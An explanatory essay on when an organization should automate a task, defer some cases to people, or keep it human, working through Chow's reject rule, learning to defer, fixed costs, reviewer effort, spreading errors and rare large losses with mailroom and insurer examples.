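# When to decline to automate a task: error costs, review costs, rare large losses and the cost of abstaining

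## The choice: automate, defer in part, or keep the task human

An organization that could give a task to an AI system has three options. It can automate the task fully, so that the system's output takes effect in every case without review. It can defer in part, letting the system decide some cases and people decide the rest. Or it can decline to automate and have people keep doing the whole task. Since the 1950s, engineers have studied a narrower choice, whether a machine should answer or abstain on a single case, and they have an exact cost rule for it. That rule only partly settles the choice among the three options, which falls to the deployer, meaning the organization that decides whether to use the system for a task and bears at least part of the consequences.

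### A mailroom with three options

Suppose a firm's mailroom receives 1,000 documents a day, including invoices, credit notes, bank statements, complaints and occasional court letters. Someone has to look at each one and send it to the right department. A vendor offers a system that reads each document, assigns it to a department and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that assignment.

Costs here are measured in units of one clerk handling one document. The review cost, c, is the cost of having a person check or redo one case, which is 1 unit. The error cost, L, is the loss from one wrong output that takes effect. A document that reaches the wrong department costs the firm 5 units on average, because someone there has to notice and send it back, and the firm pays some invoices late. These figures are illustrative, and their ratio matters more than their exact values.

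Clerks misroute documents too. Suppose they get 5 in 100 wrong. When people do everything, the average cost per document is then 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 units, and the total is 1,250 units a day. This cost and the 5% error rate are the human-only baseline, which is what the firm gets if it declines to automate. A system that misroutes 3% of documents makes fewer errors than the clerks, though more than a perfect mailroom would.

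Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without human review. Full automation has a coverage of 1. If the firm accepts 700 assignments without review and gives the other 300 documents to clerks, coverage is 0.70. The score used to select those 300 documents is the routing signal, which here is the stated confidence.

### Chow's rule for one document

A reject option allows a predictor to give no answer on a case, at a stated cost. In the mailroom, "no answer" means that the document goes to a clerk. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, rank a correct answer as least costly, then a rejection, then an error. Rejecting a case differs from answering "cannot tell". If a page has no legible addressee, "unidentifiable" may be the correct label, and giving it completes the task. *READY or Not* (2026), on the reliability of AI agents in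 businesses, likewise says that an indeterminate verdict can be a valid result of the task, while sending a result to a human reviewer is a separate decision about the deployment.

Let p be the probability that the system has assigned the right department. If the firm accepts the assignment, it loses nothing with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it sends the document to a clerk who never errs, the cost is c. Accepting is at least as cheap when

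(1 − p)L ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c/L.

If a clerk costs c = 1 per document and an error costs L = 5, the threshold is a 0.80 probability that the assignment is correct, where accepting it and using the clerk cost the same. At 0.95, accepting the assignment has an expected cost of 0.25, a quarter of the clerk's cost. At 0.60, the expected cost is 2, so the clerk is cheaper.

This is Chow's rule. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading smudged or badly printed characters as a problem of minimizing expected risk, with weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision. Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate trades off against the rejection rate.

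The rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same threshold of 0.80, where p values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With only two departments, the better guess is right at least half the time, so calling a clerk is never worthwhile if it costs at least half as much as an error.

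Evaluators of language models now use the same arithmetic. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) analyses a scoring scheme with a confidence threshold t, in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). At t = 0.80 a wrong answer scores −4, so abstaining scores one point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores five points less. These differences equal the mailroom's costs.

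Using a single L for every error is a simplification. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, objects that standard accuracy measures for document reading treat all character errors alike, though a wrong letter in a paragraph is harmless and a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00 is not. Chow's rule can account for this if each kind of error gets its own cost. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, do so for a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. In their illustrative setting, a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews, and a false alarm as much as 3. An expert should therefore review a prediction of a safe day if its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a prediction of a warm day only if its chance of error exceeds 33%.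 In the mailroom, skipping review would likewise require a much lower chance of error for letters labelled "advertising" than for those labelled "legal", because a court letter in the advertising pile does more harm than an advertisement on a lawyer's desk.

### When the reviewer also errs

The clerk in the derivation above was perfect, and the clerks in the human-only baseline were not. Let a be the probability that the clerk gets this document right, and suppose that a clerk's error costs as much as the system's. Deferral then costs c + (1 − a)L, as Yu and colleagues set it out, and the firm should accept the system's assignment when

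(1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − a)L, which is the same as p ≥ a − c/L.

For a clerk who is right 95% of the time, the bar in the mailroom drops from 0.80 to 0.75. How much the clerk's errors matter depends on the stakes:

| Error cost L (with c = 1) | Bar with a perfect reviewer | Bar with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

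As errors become more costly, the confidence required to automate approaches certainty if the reviewer is perfect, but it never exceeds the reviewer's own accuracy if the reviewer is fallible. However high the stakes, review brings no gain when the reviewer is less likely to be right than the system.

Deferral is worthwhile only when a − p is greater than c/L, meaning that the clerk's advantage in accuracy on this document, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the fee. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same condition for passing a case from one model to another. Low confidence is therefore not by itself a reason to defer. If the system has a 50% chance of reading a smudged scan correctly and a clerk has a 60% chance, accepting the system's guess has an expected cost of 2.5 units, which is less than the 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 units for asking the clerk.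 *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) concludes more generally that a system should defer on cases that are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Research on "learning to defer" trains models to do this. For example, Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives a training method in which the model learns from examples of the expert's decisions, including mistakes.

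Yu and colleagues also prove that, ignoring the fee, sending a fixed set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model. On their river data, the predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of about 93%. The measured one fell between 90% and 95%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results less accurate.

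### Coverage against risk

Chow's rule needs a value for c/L, and many firms could not supply one. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, report this as a common criticism of the cost model and describe the trade-off without using that model. Their selective classifier has two parts, a predictor and a selection function that accepts or rejects each case. Coverage is the probability of acceptance. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases. If the mailroom system decides 700 of 1,000 documents and misroutes 28 of those 700, its coverage is 0.70 and its selective risk, counting each error as 1, is 4%.

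Coverage and selective risk are each easy to improve alone. For example, a system can avoid all errors by rejecting every document, but then it is useless. A deployer needs to know the curve that shows the lowest risk attainable at each level of coverage. A given c/L corresponds to one point on that curve. If the probabilities are right, no accepted document has an error chance above c/L, so the selective risk in the mailroom cannot exceed 20% and will normally be far lower.

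A firm can also choose its point directly. It might limit errors to 2% of the assignments it lets through and seek the greatest coverage within that limit. Or, if its clerks can handle 300 documents a day, it might seek the lowest risk at a coverage of 0.70. (Chow offered this second version in 1957, as the least error for a given rejection rate.) Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a stated cost, a target risk and a target coverage all lead to the same form of strategy, which ranks cases by expected loss, accepts those under a threshold and, if necessary, randomizes among those exactly on it. The firm can therefore use a reject option without first putting a price on a misrouted complaint, although the target it chooses implies one.

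*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows movement along such a curve. Its agents answer clinical questions by writing queries to a hospital database, and a filter whose last step is Chow's rule withholds doubtful answers. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, the filter cut the best agent's coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of the answers it delivered from 54% to 69%. At penalties of four and nine points, which raised the required confidence to 0.80 and 0.90, the filter let through little or nothing. The best agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But in general, when the penalty for errors is high enough relative to the system's reliability, a rule for single cases sends almost every case to a person.

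### From one document to the decision to deploy

A deployed system that sends every document to clerks is worse than no system, because the firm has paid for it. Chow's rule has no term for such fixed costs. The firm has to connect the system to its mail, test it and monitor it, whatever share of the documents the system decides. Lonkar's plan for running a document system includes staged rollout, audit records, monitoring and repeated requalification. These costs may be small per document for a firm that handles 1,000 documents a day, but they would be significant for a branch office that handles 20.

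Chow's rule is optimal for true probabilities, but a deployer has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the probabilities contain errors. Suppose the mailroom system assigns a confidence of 0.85 to a batch of documents but is right on only 70% of them. The firm accepts them all at an expected cost of 1.5 each, when clerks would have cost 1.25 each.

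A signal that ranks risks better can still lead to worse decisions. Yu and colleagues trained a separate estimator of the river model's errors, and it ranked risky days slightly better than the model's own confidence did. But using it led to higher costs, 0.567 units a day against 0.416. Because missed warm days had such a high cost, the decision depended on distinguishing risks just under 1% from risks just over it, and 1,195 training examples were too few for that. Changing conditions can make a signal even less useful. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested confidence scores based on the number of past observations. On film ratings split by date, accuracy failed to improve with a higher confidence threshold as often as it failed to improve with random abstention.

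The reviewer's accuracy also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the fixed a with the expert's reliability at the time of the decision, which is the right correction if someone measures that reliability. The mailroom has a particular reason to measure it again after deployment. The clerks were 95% accurate on all the mail, including easy invoices, but partial deferral leaves them with the 300 hardest documents. They may also start from the machine's suggestion instead of a blank form. Lonkar would have a firm record whether reviewers catch the machine's error, as people usually expect of human oversight, or instead accept it, change a correct output, or pass an unresolved case further up.

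L is also an average, so it does not show rare large losses. One court letter left in the wrong tray past its deadline can cost more than the system saves on all the ordinary mail. Such a loss may be missing from the few months of records behind the firm's figure of 5. The rule also leaves out timing. The firm could buy the system now, or pay clerks for another year and then buy a better one, and some steps, such as letting experienced clerks go, are hard to reverse.

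"The cost of abstaining" therefore has two meanings. For one document, it is the cost of passing that document to a person, which is 1 unit in the simple version of Chow's rule and 1.25 once the clerk's errors count. For a whole deployment, it is everything the firm loses by staying with the human-only baseline, including wages it could have saved, misroutings the system would have avoided and the days a document spends waiting for a clerk. The cost for one document is always positive, but the cost for a whole deployment can be positive or negative. If partial deferral would cost 900 units a day with everything counted, the firm loses 350 a day by declining to automate. If it would cost 1,400, the firm saves 150 a day by declining.

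## Theory: from one prediction to a whole deployment

To know whether declining saves money, a deployer has to compare the full cost per case of all three options, including the costs that Chow's rule leaves out. As a larger hypothetical example than the mailroom, suppose an insurer receives 10,000 documents a month. A person costs $6 per document and misroutes 1% of them. A system costs $0.20 per document to run and routes 95% of them correctly. Each misrouted document costs the insurer $200 on average.

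### What each option costs

The human-only baseline costs 6 + 0.01 × 200 = $8.00 per document. Full automation costs 0.20 + 0.05 × 200 = $10.20. The system makes five times as many errors as people do, and the extra errors cost more than the labor it saves.

Now suppose the system is 99% accurate on the 70% of documents that its confidence scores pick out. People handle the other 30% and still err 1% of the time. Partial deferral then costs 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 × 200 + 0.3 × 8.00 = $4.00.

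| Option | System | Labor | Errors | Total per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only baseline | $0.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Full automation | $0.20 | $0.00 | $10.00 | $10.20 |
| Partial deferral, coverage 0.70 | $0.20 | $1.80 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

Partial deferral halves the cost and leaves the overall error rate at 1%, so the whole saving comes from labor. It works because the system's errors are concentrated in the difficult documents. The system is wrong on 5% of all documents but only 1% of the easy ones, so it must be wrong on about 14% of the rest. Automating a difficult document would cost about $29 in expected errors, compared with $8 for a person to handle it.

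The same comparison can be written for any deployment. Let c be a person's cost per case, L the error cost, and e people's error rate when they do all the work. Let s be the system's running cost per case, F its fixed cost per month, n the number of cases per month and q the coverage. At coverage q, the system has an error rate m(q) on the cases it decides, and people have an error rate e(q) on the cases they receive. Then:

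Human-only cost = c + e × L

Cost with the system = s + F/n + q × m(q) × L + (1 − q) × (c + e(q) × L)

Full automation is the second formula at q = 1. To find the best coverage, the insurer needs each document's chance of error, not just the average. A person costs $8 per document, including the cost of errors, so a document should go to a person if the system's chance of misrouting it exceeds 8/200, or 4%. A batch with an average error rate of 1% can contain documents well above 4%, and the insurer would save by sending those to a person too. Yu and colleagues prove that review capacity has diminishing returns. If the cases with the largest expected savings go to people first, each further review saves no more than the one before it.

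### Why declining needs a further reason

At zero coverage, people decide every case. If running the system and routing the cases cost nothing, and people work as well as before, the second formula equals the first. Because partial deferral includes this setting, a deployer who chooses the best setting can never do worse than the human-only baseline and so, by this nesting argument, should never decline to automate.

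Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, gave the choice this form. They objected that researchers compared an algorithm's average accuracy with people's and so assumed that an organization would automate every case or none. In their version, a planner chooses a set S of cases for the algorithm alone and divides a fixed budget of human effort among the remaining cases, T. If g(x) is the algorithm's expected loss on case x, and f(x, k) is the loss when people spend k units of effort on it, the planner minimizes

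the sum of g(x) over S + the sum of f(x, k) over T,

without exceeding the effort budget. Full automation puts every case in S, and the human-only baseline puts every case in T. A simple way to approximate the best division is to rank cases by how much more likely a person is to err than the algorithm, and to automate from the top of the list.

They tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, so a comparison of averages would have favored full automation. The best division of the images between doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The gain came partly from the roughly 5% of images on which doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm, and partly from using the doctors' freed time for additional readings of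 the difficult images. The insurer would save the money instead of paying for second readings, because each one costs $6 and can prevent at most $2 of expected error. If a misrouted document cost $2,000, a second reading would have to catch more than 30% of the first reader's errors to be worthwhile.

Raghu and colleagues also allowed for an organization that weighs an algorithm's error λ times as heavily as a person's. In the insurer's case, partial deferral at a coverage of 0.70 then costs $2.60 + $1.40λ, which exceeds $8.00 once λ is above about 3.9. The insurer could still automate a smaller and more reliable set. On the retinal images, the algorithm made no errors on the 35% it was most certain about, and using separate predictors of human and algorithmic error raised that share to 44%. No value of λ would justify giving such a set to people if its true error rate were zero, but a sample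 cannot establish a rate of exactly zero, as Lonkar proves for document reading. With an error rate of 1%, 300 documents in a row would still all be correct about 5% of the time.

At zero coverage, having the system costs s + F/n + (e(0) − e) × L more than using only people. These terms are the running cost, the fixed cost and the cost of any harm the system does to people's accuracy. Declining is better only when their sum exceeds the most the deployer could gain by raising coverage. An uninformative routing signal reduces that gain, as does a possible tail loss, meaning a rare loss large enough to outweigh the ordinary savings. If there is nothing to gain, even a running cost of $0.20 is enough reason to decline.

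### Fixed costs and volume

Suppose that connecting, monitoring and maintaining the insurer's system costs $40,000 a month. Partial deferral saves $4.00 per document before that cost, so the insurer breaks even at 40,000 / 4 = 10,000 documents a month, which is its present volume. With 5,000 documents, partial deferral would cost $12 per document and the insurer should decline. With 40,000, it would cost $5 and the insurer should adopt it. Two organizations with the same system, similar documents and equally good staff can therefore be right to make opposite choices if their volumes differ.

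*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats full automation, partial automation and no automation as outcomes of one cost-minimization problem. A firm chooses how accurate a system to build. Higher accuracy saves more labor, but each further gain requires disproportionately more data and computing. If each gain saves more than it costs, up to the accuracy the task requires, the firm automates fully. If further gains start to cost more than they save before that point, the firm automates partially. If the fixed cost of development alone exceeds the possible saving, the firm does not automate. A vendor that serves many firms can spread the fixed cost over all of them, which makes the system worthwhile for firms that could not have justified building their own.

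Their model counts only labor savings because it assumes the quality of the work stays at the level people already reach. That assumption fits the insurer, whose error rate is 1% with or without partial deferral. But the model would understate the value of a system that also reduces errors, as dividing the reading of retinal images did.

### Signals that cannot separate the cases

The $4.00 figure depends on the confidence scores being informative. If they weren't, every document would have the same 5% chance of being misrouted. Automating a document would cost $10 in expected errors, and giving it to a person would cost $8, so the cost at coverage q would be 8.20 + 2q. The cheapest policy would send every document to a person at $8.20, which is $0.20 more than not having the system. The insurer should then decline to automate, even though the system's average accuracy would be the same as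 before.

An uninformative signal gives the deployer no reason to automate only some cases, so the choice is between automating all of them and leaving all of them to people. Full automation is the better choice if the system is accurate enough. Here it would beat the baseline if the system's error rate were below (8.00 − 0.20)/200, or 3.9%.

Yu and colleagues applied their model of water temperatures that threaten salmon to ten other river stations, with a safeguard that sends a case to an expert when conditions differ too much from the training data. The safeguard sent every case to an expert, so the model's coverage was zero, and the experts could have done the same work without it. Sending everything to experts had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but that result depends on assuming that experts never err and have unlimited time.

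Medical statisticians have a method for testing whether a signal is worth using at all. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A doctor who has a model that predicts disease could also ignore it and treat every patient, or treat none, so the model has to beat both policies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the measure of comparison, called net benefit:

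sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. The weight w reflects how bad unnecessary treatment is compared with missed disease. A doctor who would perform up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so w is 1/9.

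Their example is a hypothetical test for high-grade prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, in a group where 10% of the men have the disease. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, while biopsying everyone and biopsying no one both score 0, so the test is worth using. A doctor who is more worried about missing a cancer might set the threshold at 5%. Biopsying everyone then scores 0.053 and the test scores 0.035, so this doctor should ignore the test. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds.

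The method carries over to deferral if "disease" means an error by the system and "treatment" means handling by a person. "Treat none" is then full automation, and "treat all" sends everything to people. The insurer saves $200 − $8 = $192 when a person handles a document that the system would have misrouted, and wastes $8 when the system would have routed it correctly, so w is 8/192, or 1/24. With the informative signal, 30 of every 100 documents go to people, including 4.3 of the 5 that the system would have misrouted. The net benefit is 0.043 − 0.257/24 = 0.0323, compared with 0.05 − 0.95/24 = 0.0104 for sending everything to people and 0 for full automation. Multiplied by $192, these are savings of $6.20 and $2.00 per document over full automation, the same differences that the cost formula gives.

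Basic net benefit leaves out the cost of the model itself. To include it, Vickers and colleagues subtract a correction called "test harm" from the model's net benefit. On this scale, the insurer's running cost of $0.20 is 0.0010, and a fixed cost of $4 per document is 0.0208. Subtracting both from 0.0323 leaves 0.0104, the same score as having people do everything without a system, which matches the earlier break-even at 10,000 documents.

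When a deployer has a reliability target instead of a price on errors, *READY or Not* looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target. There may be no such policy, but that alone does not justify declining to automate, because people may miss the target too. If the insurer required 99.5% of documents to reach the right department, partial deferral would fall short at 99%, and the insurer's own staff would also fall short.

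### Reviewers made worse by the system

If people's error rate on the routed documents is r, partial deferral costs 3.40 + 60r dollars per document. At r = 1% this is the original $4.00. It reaches $8.00 when r is about 7.7%, and above that rate the insurer should decline.

Reviewers' measured error rate could rise just because they now see only difficult documents. That would not justify declining to automate, since the same people would have misrouted the same documents without the system. This effect can raise the rate to at most 3.3%, which is what it would be if every error people make on the full stream fell within the difficult 30%. Partial deferral would then cost $5.40. For the rate to reach 7.7%, people would have to do worse on the same documents because of the system. A deployer whose reviewers' error rate triples after launch therefore needs to know how they did on similar cases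 before launch.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) offers an economic reason why people might do worse. In its model, an organization has to choose one of several projects without knowing which are good. An AI finds out with probability E, at no cost. A person finds out with a probability that depends on effort, which is unpleasant. If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so effort falls as the AI improves, and people may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the person the final say restores some of the effort, because they can then pick the project they prefer, but the organization gets only a fraction α of the best possible payoff from that project.

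With the model's simplest effort costs, an organization without an AI gets a share α of the best payoff. If it lets an AI decide, it gets E + α(1 − E)², where E is the probability that the AI finds the answer. When α is 0.9, an AI that finds the answer 80% of the time lowers the payoff from 0.9 to 0.836, and the organization should decline any AI with E below about 0.89. Giving the person the final say does not help, because the AI then has to reach 0.90. This version favors declining because it assumes that a person without an AI works hard enough to find the answer every time. When effort responds less strongly, or when the person's aims differ greatly from the organization's, a better AI is always worth having. In some stranger cases, the organization does best with a deliberately unreliable AI, or with one whose recommendations the person dislikes, because either keeps the person working.

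How far this applies to partial deferral depends on its design. If the insurer's staff decide the routed documents from scratch, their work determines the outcome every time, so they no longer have the reason to slack that Athey and colleagues describe. The risk of slacking is greater when a person checks a suggestion that is usually right.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that earlier triage models, including that of Raghu and colleagues, leave out changes in people's beliefs and effort. Agarwal and colleagues include people's response to the AI in their rule. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose that these probabilities are correct on average. Let V(x) be how often people judge the statement correctly after seeing x. Automation is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so a designer who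 wants the most correct answers should automate whenever V(x) is lower than that. For example, if people who see a probability of 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, they make the result worse, because automation would be right 95% of the time. The designer does not need to know whether they are lazy or overconfident, but the rule assumes that people's accuracy at a given x stays the same whatever else the designer automates.

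In their fact-checking experiment, accurate AI predictions reduced people's effort, but the loss of accuracy was small. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and showed people its prediction on the rest. Hiding the prediction lowered accuracy very little, which suggests that a deployer worried about its reviewers could keep them independent of the system without losing much accuracy. The authors also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced the 2024 model they had used, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Their comparison counts accuracy but not wages, so a deployer that pays its reviewers would have even less reason to keep them on that task.

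The nesting argument also assumes that whoever chooses the coverage bears the costs. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies workers who decide for themselves whether to delegate a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The AI only adds to a worker's options, so a worker who chooses well cannot be worse off, but the employer can be, because it loses more from a failure than the worker does and bears less of the worker's effort.

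The paper's illustrative settings show how this happens. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure loses the worker 6 and the employer 12. Suppose that the effort of doing the task lowers the worker's value by 2.5 and the employer's by 30% of that. A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors delegates without checking, which gives the worker 3.1, compared with 2.0 from doing the task. The employer's value then falls from 6.75 to 4.9. A worker who is good at spotting errors also delegates but finds it worthwhile to check, and the employer's value can rise to about 8.5. An employer who cannot control or observe the checking may therefore have reason to give the AI to some workers and withhold it from others.

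### Errors that spread

In all these calculations, an error on one document leaves the others unaffected. An automated agent can break that assumption. A clerk who misreads a supplier's page places one wrong order, but an agent can repeat the order until someone stops it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this with an autonomy level a, the share of actions that take effect without review. Reviewing an action costs c. An unreviewed action causes expected harm h, which grows as more of the surrounding actions also go unreviewed, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is

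T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The slope of this cost is −c + h + 2βha. Setting it to zero gives the optimum

a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

This is a minimum because the cost curve bends upward when β is positive. It applies when it lies between 0 and 1. If h is at least c, the organization should review everything, and if c is at least (1 + 2β)h, it should review nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy is not worthwhile once errors spread, but by their own formula it is when harm is low enough.

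With β = 1.5, an agent whose expected harm is a third of the review cost should take 67% of its actions without review. (The book prints 78%, which is the answer for a ratio of 0.3.) The optimal share falls to 8% at a ratio of 0.8 and is 100% at a ratio of 0.25 or less. According to the book, nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment, so the formula shows only how the answer depends on them.

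For the insurer's 7,000 easy documents, a person costs $8 per document, including errors, and an automatic decision has an expected error cost of $2. If errors did not spread, the insurer would automate them all. With β = 3, automating them all would cost $8 per document, the same as using people, and the optimum is to automate half, at an average of $6.50. Spreading errors raise the cost of the whole deployment from $4.00 to $7.15 per document. They cannot by themselves make declining the better choice, because the insurer can still choose zero autonomy, which costs exactly c. But they reduce the saving from automation, and a modest fixed cost may then exceed what is left.

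A workflow with several steps can also favor automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that let an AI carry out consecutive steps and have a person check only the last output. The chain needs one check however long it is, so the only drawback of adding a step is lower reliability, while giving the step to a person breaks the chain and requires another check or more manual work. Suppose that a chain succeeds 90% of the time, that the AI would complete the next step 98% of the time, and that a failed chain costs $50 to redo. Adding the step lowers the success rate to 88.2%, which adds $0.90 to the expected cost of redoing failed chains. A human checkpoint that costs more than $0.90 is therefore not worth keeping, even if a person would do the step better. A firm that considers each step on its own may decline to automate steps that it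 should automate together.

Demirer and colleagues assume that a person verifies the end of every chain, so a mistake wastes time, whereas Darapaneni and colleagues assume that mistaken actions take effect and do harm if nobody reviews them. Long automated chains are therefore attractive when the final check reliably finds errors from earlier steps, and dangerous when those errors have already reached a customer or a bank account by then.

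*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this final check will become the scarce part. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating, while scarce experts and slow feedback raise the cost of verifying, so firms come under pressure to deploy without verification. The insurer would face this pressure if a person cost $12 per document instead of $6. The human-only baseline would then be $14.00, while full automation would still cost $10.20. With an uninformative signal, the cheapest option would be to automate everything instead of declining, and 500 documents a month would be misrouted instead of 100. That choice is sound only if $200 covers the full cost of a misrouted document, including policyholders' losses.

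## Theory: rare large losses, liability and insurance

The insurer's average of $200 per misrouted document may leave out rare large losses. For example, if a court summons is misrouted and nobody answers it in time, the court may enter a default judgment against the insurer for, say, $5 million.

### How small the risk has to be

Partial deferral saves the insurer $4.00 per document, and the system decides 70% of the documents without review. The saving is therefore 4.00/0.70 = $5.71 for each document that the system decides, or "accepted" document. Let t be the probability that an accepted document causes the $5 million loss. The loss cancels the saving when

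t × 5,000,000 = 5.71, which gives t ≈ 1.14 in a million.

At 7,000 accepted documents a month, this is about one such loss every ten years. Fixed costs lower the limit. If they used up half of the saving, the limit would be 0.57 in a million.

The insurer would probably not detect a risk of this size from its records. If the risk is 1.14 in a million, the insurer has a 91% chance of going a year without the loss, and its records for such a year would show an average error cost of $200. The true average error cost on accepted documents would be about $771, because one error in 8,750 costs $5 million.

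A record with no losses puts an upper limit on the probability of a loss. If n cases are independent and each has probability t of causing the loss, the chance of seeing none is (1 − t)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on t is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. To bring the limit down to 1.14 in a million, the insurer needs about 2.6 million accepted documents without such a loss, which would take 31 years.

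| Time without a $5 million loss | Accepted documents | 95% upper limit on the risk | Expected loss per accepted document at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7,000 | 429 in a million | $2,143 |
| 1 year | 84,000 | 36 in a million | $179 |
| 10 years | 840,000 | 3.6 in a million | $18 |
| 31 years | 2.6 million | 1.14 in a million | $5.71 |

If one such loss occurred along the way, the insurer would need about 4.2 million documents, or 49 years, to show the same thing.

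A short record is not evidence of danger, because a system with no risk of a large loss would also have a clean first year. With so little data, the insurer has to reason about how a $5 million loss could arise. Suppose that only legal papers can cause one, and that they make up 500 of the 7,000 documents the system accepts each month. Automating an easy document saves $6, so giving all 500 to people would cost $3,000 of the $40,000 monthly saving and remove the risk. But the system would first have to recognize the legal papers, and mistaking a summons for a routine letter is the error that could cause the loss. A separate postal address for legal papers would be safer, because sorting them would not depend on the model.

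The calculation also assumes that people never cause the $5 million loss, but they miss deadlines too. If people lose a critical summons once in a million documents, the system can do so 2.14 times in a million before the saving disappears. The rule of three also applies to the human rate, but the insurer may have a longer record of human decisions. A firm that has handled 10,000 documents a month for 20 years can estimate the human rate from 2.4 million decisions, provided that someone kept track of the large losses.

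### Errors that every copy shares

The rule of three applies to independent cases. Clerks' mistakes are partly independent, since one clerk may be tired while the next is alert. However, a wrong instruction in the training manual can mislead all of them. Mistakes by copies of one AI model are much less independent, because the copies have the same training and usually receive the same updates. A page layout that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

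In the extreme case, a flawed monthly update always causes the $5 million loss, and nothing else does. The insurer then breaks even at a 0.8% chance of a flaw per update, because the expected loss, 0.8% of $5 million, equals the monthly saving of $40,000. Showing that the risk is below 0.8% takes 375 clean updates, which is again 31 years.

The insurer can learn more from other firms if their errors are independent. Together, 100 firms of the same size using the system would then collect 2.6 million accepted documents in less than four months. But if a flawed update hits all of them at once, a month of clean records from 100 firms counts as one observation, and the wait is still 31 years.

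*READY or Not* avoids this kind of overcounting. It does not count repeated runs of the same task as new cases, and it groups cases from the same patient, customer or site when it calculates uncertainty. By the same logic, testing a single model version, even on many documents, provides little evidence about flaws introduced in the next version.

Shared errors don't change a single firm's average loss, but they make very large combined losses more likely for anyone who covers all 100 firms. At the break-even risk, if errors were independent, the group would average 0.8 losses a month and have more than five in about one month in 5,000. If errors were fully shared, most months would have no losses, but 0.8% of months would have 100 losses at once, for a total of $500 million.

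### Limits on the tail

A deployer can also limit large losses directly, instead of including them in an average. A chance constraint sets a maximum probability for a loss above a given size:

Pr(loss ≥ ℓ) ≤ ε.

For example, the insurer might accept at most a 2% chance per year of losing $5 million. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst outcomes. At a level of 95%, it is the average over the worst 5% of years. *READY or Not* allows either measure as an extra condition on a deployment, and calculates CVaR at level α as

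CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where L is the loss and η is a cutoff. The best cutoff is the loss that only a share 1 − α of outcomes exceed, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it.

Suppose the insurer somehow knows that the system causes the $5 million loss 1.14 times in a million documents and that people cause it 0.1 times in a million. Leaving ordinary errors aside, its two main options look like this:

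| Option | Chance of a $5 million loss in a year | Average large loss per year | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only baseline | 1.2% | $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| Partial deferral, coverage 0.70 | 9.5% | $498,000 | $5.5 million |

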